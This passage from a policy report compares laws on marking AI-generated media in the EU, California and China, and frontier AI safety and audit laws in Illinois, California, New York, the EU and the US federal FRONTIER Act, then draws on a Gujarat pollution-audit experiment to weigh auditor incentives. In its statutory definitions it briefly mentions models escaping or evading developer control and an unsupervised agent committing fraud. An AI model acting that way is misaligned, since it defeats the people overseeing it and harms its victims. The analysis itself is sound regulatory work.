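The code lists the changes that a mark should withstand, including screenshots, cropping, mirroring, printing and scanning a picture, and filming a screen with a camera. It also requires providers to assess attacks, including attempts to copy a mark onto other content. But it sets no numerical threshold for passing. It calls for "low error rates" without giving a figure and states that there is no quantitative metric for effectiveness. If a provider's detector found the watermark in 60 of 100 screenshots, the provider could argue that this is the best anyone can reasonably achieve. A regulator would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps by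 showing that a competitor's detector finds 90.

California's act has a similar weakness. It requires a hidden disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only to the extent technically feasible. The disclosure must also be consistent with widely accepted industry standards. Metadata meets such a standard but is easy to remove, so a provider that used only metadata would satisfy the standards requirement more easily than the permanence requirement.

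Critics of marking laws object that fixed techniques become outdated. The EU reasonably addresses this by keeping the four tests in the statute, where they can stay, and putting the techniques in a code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission. A provider may also replace the two layers with one or more other techniques if it can prove that the replacement works at least as well. There are no recognised benchmarks for this yet, so a provider may rely on its own documented testing, which the authorities can review. If the Commission judges a code inadequate, it can impose common rules.

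This flexibility is also why the code lacks firm numbers. Changing technology doesn't justify leaving them out, though. A threshold set in 2026 might be too easy to meet by 2028, but an expert body could update it as readily as a list of techniques.

Some companies object to the complexity. PPC Land reports that Meta signed the code but warned against a growing number of labels "overwhelming people" and burdening providers. Google also signed and raised a similar concern about adding regulation while the technology is unsettled. Meta's concern about overwhelming people applies more to visible labels than to hidden marks, which most people never see. The complexity does burden companies that operate everywhere, since the railway picture might need a signed record for the EU, a unique identifier for California and large letters for China.

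### A detector for the public

The European Commission treats marking and detection as two parts of one duty, because a hidden mark is useless to people who can't read it. A provider that watermarks every image but offers no means of detecting the watermark breaks the law.

Under the European Commission's code, a provider can run an online detection service, release detection software, or publish a specification that others can use to build a detector. The general public must be able to check any content it may see. Detection must be free, although a provider with fewer than one million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if its costs are substantial. Journalists, independent researchers, civil society groups and regulators get free access with no volume limit. Unlimited access matters for outside testing because a laboratory may need to check thousands of altered files.

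Providers can limit access to plain-text detectors to verified experts until the technology improves, because the results may be misleading. This protects a student from a teacher who takes a weak result as proof of cheating, but it also leaves the student unable to check the result.

Under the code, a new detector must also be able to read the marks that the old one could, and a provider that goes out of business must give its detector to the authorities. Users can download a signed copy of a detection result, which would help a newspaper prove later what the detector had reported.

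People who want to check a picture must also know which company's detector to use. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make this easier by supporting a common method for querying several detectors, adding a public signpost to each file that identifies the right detector, joining other companies in a shared detector, or finding an equally good solution. A signpost might still be readable in the screenshot of the railway picture, and then a reader wouldn't need to guess that OpenAI's system had made it.

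California also requires a free, public detector. Users must be able to upload a file or give a web address, and other software must be able to use the tool automatically. A provider may impose reasonable limits to prevent demonstrable security risks. China doesn't require a public detector because it expects platforms to check content and tell readers the result. This is easier for readers, but it makes it harder for independent researchers to find out whether the provider or the platform is at fault.

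### Evidence of compliance

None of the three laws requires an independent audit of marking. The EU relies on companies to test themselves and on regulators to check them. California relies on public enforcement and a detector that anyone can use, and China relies on filings, platforms and government agencies.

The EU code comes closest to an audit. A signatory must keep a high-level description of how it has carried out each measure. It must test its marks and detector under realistic conditions before putting the system on the market and regularly afterwards, and follow up well-founded reports of failures. If a regulator makes a reasoned request, the signatory must hand over the description and give access to its marking and detection tools.

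But the company chooses the tests. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the European Commission's code lets signatories use internal benchmarks and industry best practice. They "may involve independent experts" but don't have to. In a hypothetical example, a detector finds 99% of watermarks after light compression and 70% after the heavier compression that a popular social network applies. A provider that tested only light compression could truthfully report 99%. The requirement for realistic conditions should rule this out, but someone outside the company would have to notice that the heavier compression wasn't tested.

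By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the providers' part of the code, according to the European Commission's list. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Midjourney, which makes images, or ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic speech. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in other ways. They may have to compare their own measures with the code's and may receive more requests for information.

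According to the code, adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so a regulator can still find that a signatory's watermark fails one of the four tests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that complying with the code creates "a presumption of compliance", which could overstate the benefit of signing.

To check compliance with California's act, an investigator can generate pictures with the product, inspect their hidden disclosures and upload them to the detector. The act doesn't require a test report or a compliance file, and an investigator who finds a failure through these tests won't have a record of when it began or whether the company knew.

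In China, providers submit material about their labelling when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment. App stores must also check this material before they accept an app. These steps give information to officials before a product reaches the public, but not to outsiders.

### Regulators and fines

The EU leaves most enforcement to national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale. The AI Office is responsible only in certain cases, such as when the same company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on. The AI Office would therefore supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise a small company's app built on OpenAI's model.

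According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies the limit is the higher figure, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure.

Regulators have had little time to use these powers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, was published on 24 July 2026. The law gave providers of systems already on the market before August an extra four months, until 2 December, to comply with the marking duty. Since then, the same duty has applied to old and new systems, though providers don't have to go back and mark content from before 2 August.

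California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider whose detector didn't work for 30 days would owe $150,000, and a full year would cost $1.825 million, plus legal fees. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, but private citizens can't. The penalty doesn't rise with turnover, so for a large provider it is much lighter than the EU fine.

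The California act also faces some legal uncertainty. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with national policy. Pillsbury reports that earlier that year a federal court struck down significant portions of another California law because federal law overrode it. That law required platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. The AI Transparency Act is less vulnerable to that argument because it mostly requires platforms to preserve and display information, and doesn't make them judge whether a post is deceptive. Its platform duties could still face a lawsuit when they begin in January.

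China's labelling measures set no fines and leave punishment to several agencies under existing laws. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI allow warnings, correction orders and suspension of a service. The Cyberspace Administration made missing labels one target of an enforcement campaign in April 2025, before the measures took effect.

### What a mark reveals about its maker

A record of where a picture came from could expose the person who made it. For example, if someone used an AI tool to illustrate an anonymous account of police abuse, the record could help the police find them.

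The European Commission responds that marking concerns how content was made, not who made it. Its guidelines say providers shouldn't process information about the creator in order to mark content. The code tells providers to keep privacy-sensitive details out of the optional extra metadata unless they are strictly necessary or the user asks for them. It encourages providers to store any such details separately from the AI mark. It also requires detectors to delete an uploaded file immediately after checking it. Otherwise, a journalist who checked a confidential picture might leave a copy with the company that made the detector.

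California's law lets the detector reveal information about the system but not about the person. The unique identifier it requires in the mark is more troubling. A stranger could learn nothing about the customer from it, but a provider that also kept account records might be able to link the two, and a court could order it to do so. The EU's minimum requirement is safer in this respect because the mark only has to say that AI made the picture.

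China offers the least anonymity. Metadata must include the provider's name or code and a number for the content, and the six-month record identifies people who asked for files without visible labels. Providers must also verify their users' real identities, so the record may lead to a named person. The privacy objection is therefore a strong argument against some marking laws, but a law can require marking without requiring anyone to record who made the content.

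### Open models and people who ignore the law

The hardest objection to answer is that the people most likely to deceive others are the least likely to mark their pictures. Someone can download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and run it on a home computer. If a separate program adds the watermark after the model has made the picture, the user can delete that program.

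The EU law covers only part of this chain. A developer that releases a complete image generator under an open-source licence has the same marking duty as any other provider, but one that publishes only the model does not, because Article 50 applies to systems. The European Commission encourages but does not require such developers to build the watermark into the model, which makes it harder to remove. Under the code, companies should prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, though for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough. A private person who runs the model at home has no duty as a deployer.

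From January 2027, California will also bar websites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly providing a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This could affect far more models than a duty on individual developers, since many people get their models from a few large sites. But a site can check only the version it offers, and it can't stop people from altering that version after downloading it or hosting the altered model abroad.

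China prohibits people from maliciously deleting, forging or hiding marks and from supplying tools to do so. Signatories of the EU code promise not to offer or advertise such tools. These bans may keep removal tools out of ordinary app stores, where casual users would find them, but they probably won't deter a criminal who is already using a synthetic picture to commit fraud.

Marking laws are still useful if they cover the most popular services. Many misleading pictures come from people who wouldn't bother to install a model or strip a watermark, and others begin as harmless jokes that strangers later repost as news. But as more honest providers comply, people may come to trust any picture without a mark, which could make an unmarked fake more convincing.

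California's rule for cameras is partly a response to this problem, because it helps people prove that a photograph is genuine. Cameras, phones and sound recorders first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must by default record the maker, the device and the time in each file, as far as technically feasible. A missing record won't prove much for many years, because older devices will still be in use. A valid record won't always prove that the scene was real either, since a new camera pointed at a screen showing the flooded station would also produce one.

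## Writing a legal duty to manage safety risks and submit to audit

A law on dangerous models is harder to enforce than a law on marking because most of the evidence about safety measures is inside the company. Legislators have responded with three duties of increasing strength: to publish a safety framework, to follow it and report serious incidents, and to have an outsider audit compliance.

### Publishing a framework and following it

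California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them. If the law required only publication, a developer could legally describe excellent tests and run none of them. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the risk is imminent.

New York's RAISE Act has very similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it cuts the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours. Its penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

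Neither law requires an audit. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins point out that developers write this policy themselves. A developer that skipped a promised test would break the law, but the state might find out only if an employee reported it or something went wrong.

### Which companies Illinois covers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US state law to require annual third-party audits of frontier developers. It passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028.

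The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the act would cover the model.

Only large frontier developers need a framework and an audit. These are companies whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The audit duty begins 90 days after a developer qualifies as large. A company that first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin on 1 April.

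Revenue is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a laboratory's models are. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors but few customers could train a model above the computing threshold without needing a framework or an audit. It would still have to publish a basic report on each model it released and report critical safety incidents.

However, the definition of such an incident includes unauthorized access to a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore have no duty to report stolen weights to Illinois until somebody was hurt.

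### What the auditor checks

The audit covers Section 10 of the act, which contains the framework duties. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover models the developer uses only internally. The developer must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use every three months. Section 10 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. The deadlines for reporting incidents are in Section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer met them.

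The developer largely decides how demanding its framework is. Suppose it promises to test every model for biological-weapons risks before release. In 2028 it releases four models but tests one of them ten days after its release. An auditor could discover this from dated logs and report it as a deviation from the framework.

But suppose another developer promises in its framework only to ask each model twenty easy questions about biology. If it asks all twenty before every release, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance. The developer must also describe in the framework how it incorporates recognised standards and best practices, which gives the auditor some grounds for criticism. But the act sets no minimum for the tests, so the audit mainly shows whether the developer kept its promises rather than whether they were good enough.

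### Competence, independence and access

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, who doesn't need a licence or the state's approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm might therefore qualify if it had already worked with such experts.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning the developer's shares would surely count, but a consulting contract might not, so a firm that helped write a framework could perhaps audit compliance with it. The auditor would have to disclose any conflict of interest in its report, which would warn readers but wouldn't make the auditor independent.

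The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but auditors of frontier AI are still developing theirs. Brundage and colleagues proposed their assurance levels only in 2026. In the first years, two competent auditors could reasonably use quite different methods.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The act doesn't expressly guarantee interviews with staff or access to the model. An auditor could argue that the audit requires both, but a reluctant developer could offer documents instead.

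The developer may also impose security restrictions, such as making the auditor read files on its premises, forbidding copying and limiting note-taking. Some restrictions are clearly justified, especially for files on how the company guards its weights. But an auditor who had to review 300 test logs without taking notes would struggle to support the findings or let a colleague check them.

### The report and its readers

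The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The auditor must describe the methods and the information reviewed, list the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and sign the results.

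"Substantially" leaves much to the auditor's judgment. If a developer tested three of its four models on time, one auditor might call this substantial compliance and another might not. The required description of deviations reduces this problem, because readers could learn about the late test whichever conclusion the auditor reached.

Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of it, along with a brief summary. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

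The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request access to the report, but the developer may redact their copies too. This is a serious weakness because the audited company makes the first decision about what its regulator can read. The attorney general might obtain the full text through a lawsuit, and the act covers cases where the state holds unredacted copies, but it provides no quick way to challenge a redaction.

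The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer must hire an auditor every year, but the 30-day deadline for publishing the report starts only when the developer receives it, so the first results might not appear until 2029.

### Penalties and federal equivalents

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers can incur these penalties by failing to have an audit, publish a required document, report an incident or follow their own frameworks, or by making false statements. For the smallest company with an audit duty, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

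An unfavourable audit isn't itself a violation, but the conduct it describes may be one. The act doesn't penalise auditors for careless work or allow private citizens to sue under it.

The act also does not let any official stop a release because a model is dangerous. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

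A developer can comply with Illinois law by following federal rules instead, if the state's emergency management agency has designated those rules. The agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. A developer that opts for the federal rules and fails to follow them violates Illinois law.

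No federal measure seems to meet these conditions yet. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI in June 2026, but Latham & Watkins describes the order's government review of new models as voluntary.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would have outsiders judge both whether a developer's framework is good enough and whether the developer follows it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It hasn't become law, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

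The bill defines two classes of company by their total revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. The laboratory with $5 billion from investors could therefore fall under the federal bill despite having too little revenue for Illinois's audit duty. It would not be covered if its revenue over the three years was only $40 million.

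Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The developer would choose the auditor, who wouldn't need a licence. But the auditor would have a broader right of access than in Illinois, because it would expressly include staff, records and systems.

Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed IVO. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences, and developers would choose among the licensed organizations. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods they intended to use. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

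The IVO would report at least every six months and send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't delay or redact a bad report before the regulator saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those plans were adequate.

Unlike an auditor in Illinois, the IVO could object that twenty easy biology questions were too few. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill partly because it licenses people to make such judgments instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This allows the methods to change as models do.

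However, the bill's test of adequacy is open to criticism because a developer must reduce catastrophic risk only enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $200 billion but had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that cost $10 trillion. The expected loss would be $100 billion, so the model could pass. The definition permits this, though the Under Secretary could perhaps prevent it through stricter rules for assessments.

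The duty to hire an IVO could also be delayed, because it would begin up to a year after the government first licensed one with room for clients. If no suitable organization applied, very large developers would face only the compliance audit.

### Who could stop a dangerous model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer wouldn't need permission to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that discovered such a risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and in an emergency could do so without warning the developer first. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Disobeying an order could carry a penalty of $10 million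 a day, and a person who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

Anthropic favours a slower procedure in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

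Each of these procedures carries a danger. Someone using a model to attack a power grid could do great harm while a court considers the evidence. But an official who can switch off a company's main product may misuse that power, for example to punish a political opponent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after the Trump administration targeted it. Under the draft, judges would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. They would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require them to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

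The FRONTIER Act seems better balanced. The government can act before harm occurs, but its orders expire quickly, and it has to justify them at a hearing if the developer asks for one. A developer can challenge a final order in court, where the judge can set it aside if it's arbitrary or unlawful.

Anthropic's draft is also weaker on evaluators. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own qualifications. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim says the department couldn't set standards to prevent this, but still considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on risks from automated AI research.

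TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU already has binding duties for the most capable models, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how providers can meet them. Independent experts wrote this code, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It is separate from the 2026 code on marking. The AI Act presumes that the stricter safety duties apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

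Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as well as running their own tests. The companies choose the evaluators, who need relevant expertise and adequate security but no licence. The evaluators test the model, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework.

The promise has two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It also doesn't need them if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company might also find nobody because it offered unattractive terms.

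As with the marking code, signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the AI Act's duties another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers don't need its approval before releasing a model.

| Law or proposal | Who chooses the outsider | Licence | Power to stop a model | Status |
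|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | No | None | Signed in July 2026; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | No | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Introduced in July 2026; not law |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Very large developer, from licensed IVOs | Yes | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Same bill |
| Anthropic's draft | Apparently the developer | No, only registration | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Draft; Anthropic promised changes in October 2026 |
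| EU general-purpose AI code | Developer | No | European Commission, under the AI Act | Published in July 2025; signing is voluntary |

Developers choose their own checkers under all of these schemes. Only the FRONTIER Act would let a regulator remove an unsuitable organization from the list, and only for the largest companies.

### The cost of audits and the advantage of size

Suitable auditors are rare. Latham & Watkins expect Illinois's requirements to limit the choice of auditors considerably at first. Traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the developers. With few firms to choose from, audits will probably be expensive.

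The burden would be heaviest for the smallest companies covered. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer that has just passed $500 million, but 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Large developers can also hire the best auditors early and have more influence over the industry practices that auditors use as standards. Critics can therefore argue that audit laws protect established companies from competitors.

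The $500 million threshold is a good answer to much of this objection. A start-up with $20 million in revenue needs no audit in Illinois, and a company that can train a model with 10^26 operations can probably afford one. The delay until 2028 also gives auditing firms time to hire and train people. Latham & Watkins advises developers to start looking for auditors now. It says companies that already comply in California and New York need to make only modest changes to meet Illinois's other duties.

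The shortage of auditors is harder to dismiss. If only three firms could do the work and the largest developers had hired all of them, a newly covered company might not find an auditor within 90 days. SB 315 makes no exception for this. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report annually on whether there were enough IVOs and what was keeping others out. The Act would also delay the duty to hire an IVO until one had capacity, although this might leave risky models without an adequate check.

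### Different states, different rules

Developers may also face a different safety law in every state. For now, the laws of California, New York and Illinois are closer to the de facto national standard described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) than to the emerging patchwork that Levi and colleagues warn of. All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and a company can comply with all of them despite their main differences. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets New York's and Illinois's normal deadlines as well as California's 15-day deadline.

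OpenAI supports this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Its support suggests that a large company can bear the costs, but is weak evidence that smaller ones can. The laws could also diverge as more states act. Illinois has already added an audit that California and New York don't require.

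Congress could remove the differences by preempting, or overriding, state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. States could still protect children and enforce general consumer and civil-rights laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws targeted by the bill's restriction on states.

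The bill's timing is a problem, even if supporters of preemption can reasonably say that one strong federal law is better than fifty state laws. The ban on state rules would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. If the bill became law in March 2027, California apparently could no longer enforce its framework duty, and the federal one might not apply until March 2028. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

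Preemption also makes it harder to correct a weak federal law. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law meets a minimum standard, which Anthropic's own leaked draft arguably fails to meet.

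Some Republicans also oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. At the signing in Illinois, Pritzker defended state action by arguing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act, the Daily Herald reports. Developers that want uniform rules therefore have to wait for Congress, which may not agree on them. Until then, Illinois's provision on equivalent federal rules is a sensible compromise, because the state gives up its own requirements only once a federal law includes a comparable audit.

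### A safety audit can miss the marking

None of the American safety laws or bills requires an auditor to check whether a company marks its synthetic media. They deal with catastrophic risk, which Illinois's act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control.

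A person who uses ChatGPT to make the picture of the flooded railway station and posts it to frighten travellers doesn't fit this definition. Section 10 also doesn't require OpenAI to add a watermark, so an auditor would have no reason to check the detector. The company could pass its Illinois audit even if the watermark failed in every screenshot of the picture.

A few cases involve both provenance and safety. If an AI agent acting without human oversight used fake videos to steal more than $1 billion, the theft could meet Illinois's definition. But the auditor would look at how the developer controlled the agent, not at whether the videos carried a watermark.

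The EU's general-purpose AI code comes somewhat closer, because it lists large-scale harmful manipulation among the risks companies must assess. An outside evaluator might therefore test how persuasively a model can deceive people. Article 50 and the 2026 marking code separately cover whether the model's pictures carry a readable mark, and the marking code doesn't require an independent audit.

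## Choosing, paying and licensing the auditor

Under Illinois's audit law and the proposed FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays the firm that audits it, so the auditor gains by being lenient. Suppose an audit earns the auditor $1 million in profit a year, and a satisfied client usually stays for five years. If an honest but harsh first report makes the client 50 percentage points more likely to leave, it puts the four remaining years of profit at risk and costs the auditor $2 million on average. The auditor can avoid this loss without lying, by picking an easy sample, accepting a manager's explanation or calling a serious failure minor.

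An auditor also has a reputation to protect, since a report that nobody believes won't reassure investors or insurers. That helps when the client wants a credible report, but a client that needs a report only because the law requires it may prefer whichever auditor finds the fewest problems.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that has required its more polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit since 1996. The plants hire and pay private firms to do the audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement.

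The old system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports. But auditors, plants and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants outside the reform paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements. An honest firm would have struggled to compete at that price. The auditor writing for Federal News Network fears the same undercutting in AI.

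The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
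- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules. About 56% of those readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 84% as within them. Roughly 29 of every 100 audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied. Under the new rules the figure was about 5 in 100, around 80% lower.

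The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would look acceptable without looking too good. For airborne particles, auditors under the old rules put 73% of their readings in that range, while the colleges found only 19% there. Under the new rules the auditors' share fell to 39%, but the colleges found only 14% at those plants, so some false reporting continued.

Several audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more honestly under the new ones. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed the reports, because it rules out the explanation that the reform attracted more honest firms.

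About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This pattern is consistent with the regulator saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11.

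The regulator's willingness to punish was probably essential, because honest reports might have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

### Why the four changes can't be separated

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately.

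When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the researchers didn't randomize this change, so something else happening at the same time could have contributed. They also found tentative evidence that audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules when the colleges had recently rechecked the firms' work.

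The changes probably also depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditor but nobody repeats the readings, a plant can secretly pay extra for a good report. Lenient auditors still win more business if plants choose their own auditors, even when colleges repeat the readings. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. A legislature that adopted only the cheapest change couldn't expect false reports to fall by 80%.

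AI audits are harder to check by repetition than pollution audits, because they depend partly on judgment. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney and compare its result with the first. Some parts of an AI audit are also easy to repeat. A second laboratory can test marking by running the same compressed pictures through the same detector, and a second team can check from dated logs whether a safety test took place before a release. But whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgment, and two honest teams might disagree. Paying auditors to match a second team could then push them towards conventional answers.

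There are also far fewer companies. If ten developers needed audits, repeating one in five would mean only one or two repeat audits a year. Gujarat's colleges avoided this problem by repeating a fifth of the readings rather than a fifth of the complete audits. AI audits could do the same. If an auditor had reviewed 300 test logs, a second team could review 60 of them, chosen at random. This would add about $1 million to a $5 million audit if each part cost as much to repeat as it did the first time.

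### Rotation, liability and public auditors

Most proposals for AI rely on conflict-of-interest rules, which typically stop an auditor from owning shares in the client, checking its own consulting work or accepting a fee that depends on the result. Illinois has a short version of these rules. They are inexpensive and remove some obvious dangers, but they don't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

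Mandatory rotation limits how long one auditor can keep a client. It gives the auditor less reason to please the client and brings in someone new who might notice what the last auditor missed. But Gujarat's three-year limit was already in force when auditors were falsifying readings. A plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one, so rotation seems much more useful if the company doesn't choose the replacement. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation for financial auditors in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it. For frontier AI, rotation would also force out auditors who had spent years learning how a developer's systems work, and perhaps only two or three other firms could take over.

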